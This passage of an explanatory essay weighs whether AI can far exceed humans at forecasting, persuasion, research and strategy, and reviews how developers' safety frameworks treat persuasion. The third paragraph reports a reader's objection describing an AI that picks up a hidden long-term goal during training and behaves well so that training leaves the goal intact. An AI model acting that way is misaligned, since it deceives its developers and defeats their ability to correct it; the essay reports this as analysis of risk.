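Whether they are right depends on how uncertain each step of a plan is. Suppose a plan needs ten things to go right. If each has a 50% chance, the plan works about once in 1,000 tries. A planner who raises each chance to 54% succeeds about twice in 1,000, so the plan still almost always fails. If each step starts at 90%, the plan works 35% of the time, and raising each step to 95% brings this to 60%. Better planning therefore adds most to the chance of success when the steps are already fairly predictable.

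Weather forecasting supports Barak and Edelman, since making the starting data ten times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by five days at most. But a planner can take one step, see what happens and change the rest of the plan, so she doesn't have to predict every step at the start. Someone who reacts faster and makes fewer mistakes at each step could win in the long run without predicting any further ahead than her rivals.

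A reader replying to the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* objected that the essay considers only one route to disaster, in which people rely on AI for its skill at long-range planning. In another route, an AI picks up an arbitrary long-term goal during training, then performs well so that further training doesn't change the goal. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour, so developers couldn't tell from that behaviour which goal the AI had. The AI would need to understand how its own training works, but this may be much easier than predicting an election ten years away, so a low ceiling on political forecasting would do little to rule out this route.

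### Expectations of superhuman persuasion

Some prominent people expect persuasion to be one of the first skills in which AI far exceeds humans. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and warned that this could have strange outcomes. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, AI systems become far better than people at politics and persuasion, and gain influence over governments partly by giving good advice.

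Altman's prediction has proved correct in a narrow sense, since by 2026 AI was beating elite debaters in short text conversations while still lacking many ordinary human abilities. The strange outcomes are harder to find. Reeves writes in AGI Friday that he kept getting the answer from two leading AI models that AI was already superhuman at persuasion, and that he didn't believe it. He tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis, which he doesn't accept for forecasting.

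Kokotajlo's record shows that a forecast can be right about the technology and wrong about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor call the description of coming language models in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* eerily accurate. In the same essay, he expected AI-powered propaganda to reshape politics. He later conceded, in a discussion with one of them, that most of his predictions about society had not even got the direction of change right.

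AI developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model would count as "high" risk if its messages were more persuasive than typical human writing, and as "critical" if it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

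Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its 2024 policy but set no threshold, on the grounds that nobody understood persuasion well enough yet. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

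Under OpenAI's old definitions, the AI that beat the debaters would probably have counted as high risk, and nothing in the published experiments comes close to critical. If the ceiling on persuading people to harm themselves is low, no model will reach the critical level, and dropping the persuasion category does little harm. But a threshold based on skill alone doesn't cover the danger of an AI that is only as persuasive as a good human but holds a million conversations at once.

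### From forecasting to research and strategy

Alexander treats forecasting as a test of how far AI can exceed humans at other messy skills. Reeves compares this to concluding that superintelligence is harmless because it can't beat a child at Candy Land, a board game that involves no skill. Reeves's point is that we can't infer anything about games of skill from a low ceiling in a game of chance.

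In mathematics and much of science, unlike in forecasting, researchers can check an answer once they have it and discard the failures. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If it makes 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one proof. In forecasting, every forecast counts towards the forecaster's score, and nobody can pick out the good ones until the events have happened. Running more copies of an AI, or running it faster, can therefore improve the quality of research in a way that it can't improve a forecast. De Neufville doubted that language models could produce insights at the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind a year later, after AI solved important open problems in mathematics.

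Other parts of research look more like forecasting. A scientist has to guess which question is worth a year of work, and she may never learn whether another would have been better. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Such evidence shows what AI could do in 2026 but doesn't establish a limit on what it could do later.

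Strategy resembles forecasting more than mathematics does. A general or chief executive has to predict what will happen if she acts, and AI forecasters have been weakest on conditional questions of this kind. She often has to persuade others to follow her too, so ceilings on both skills would limit her. The size of the effect depends on how often she acts. A company that sets thousands of prices a day is like the bettor with 1,000 bets, and will almost certainly profit from a small advantage. A government decides once whether to go to war, and a 4-point improvement in its forecast usually won't change the decision.
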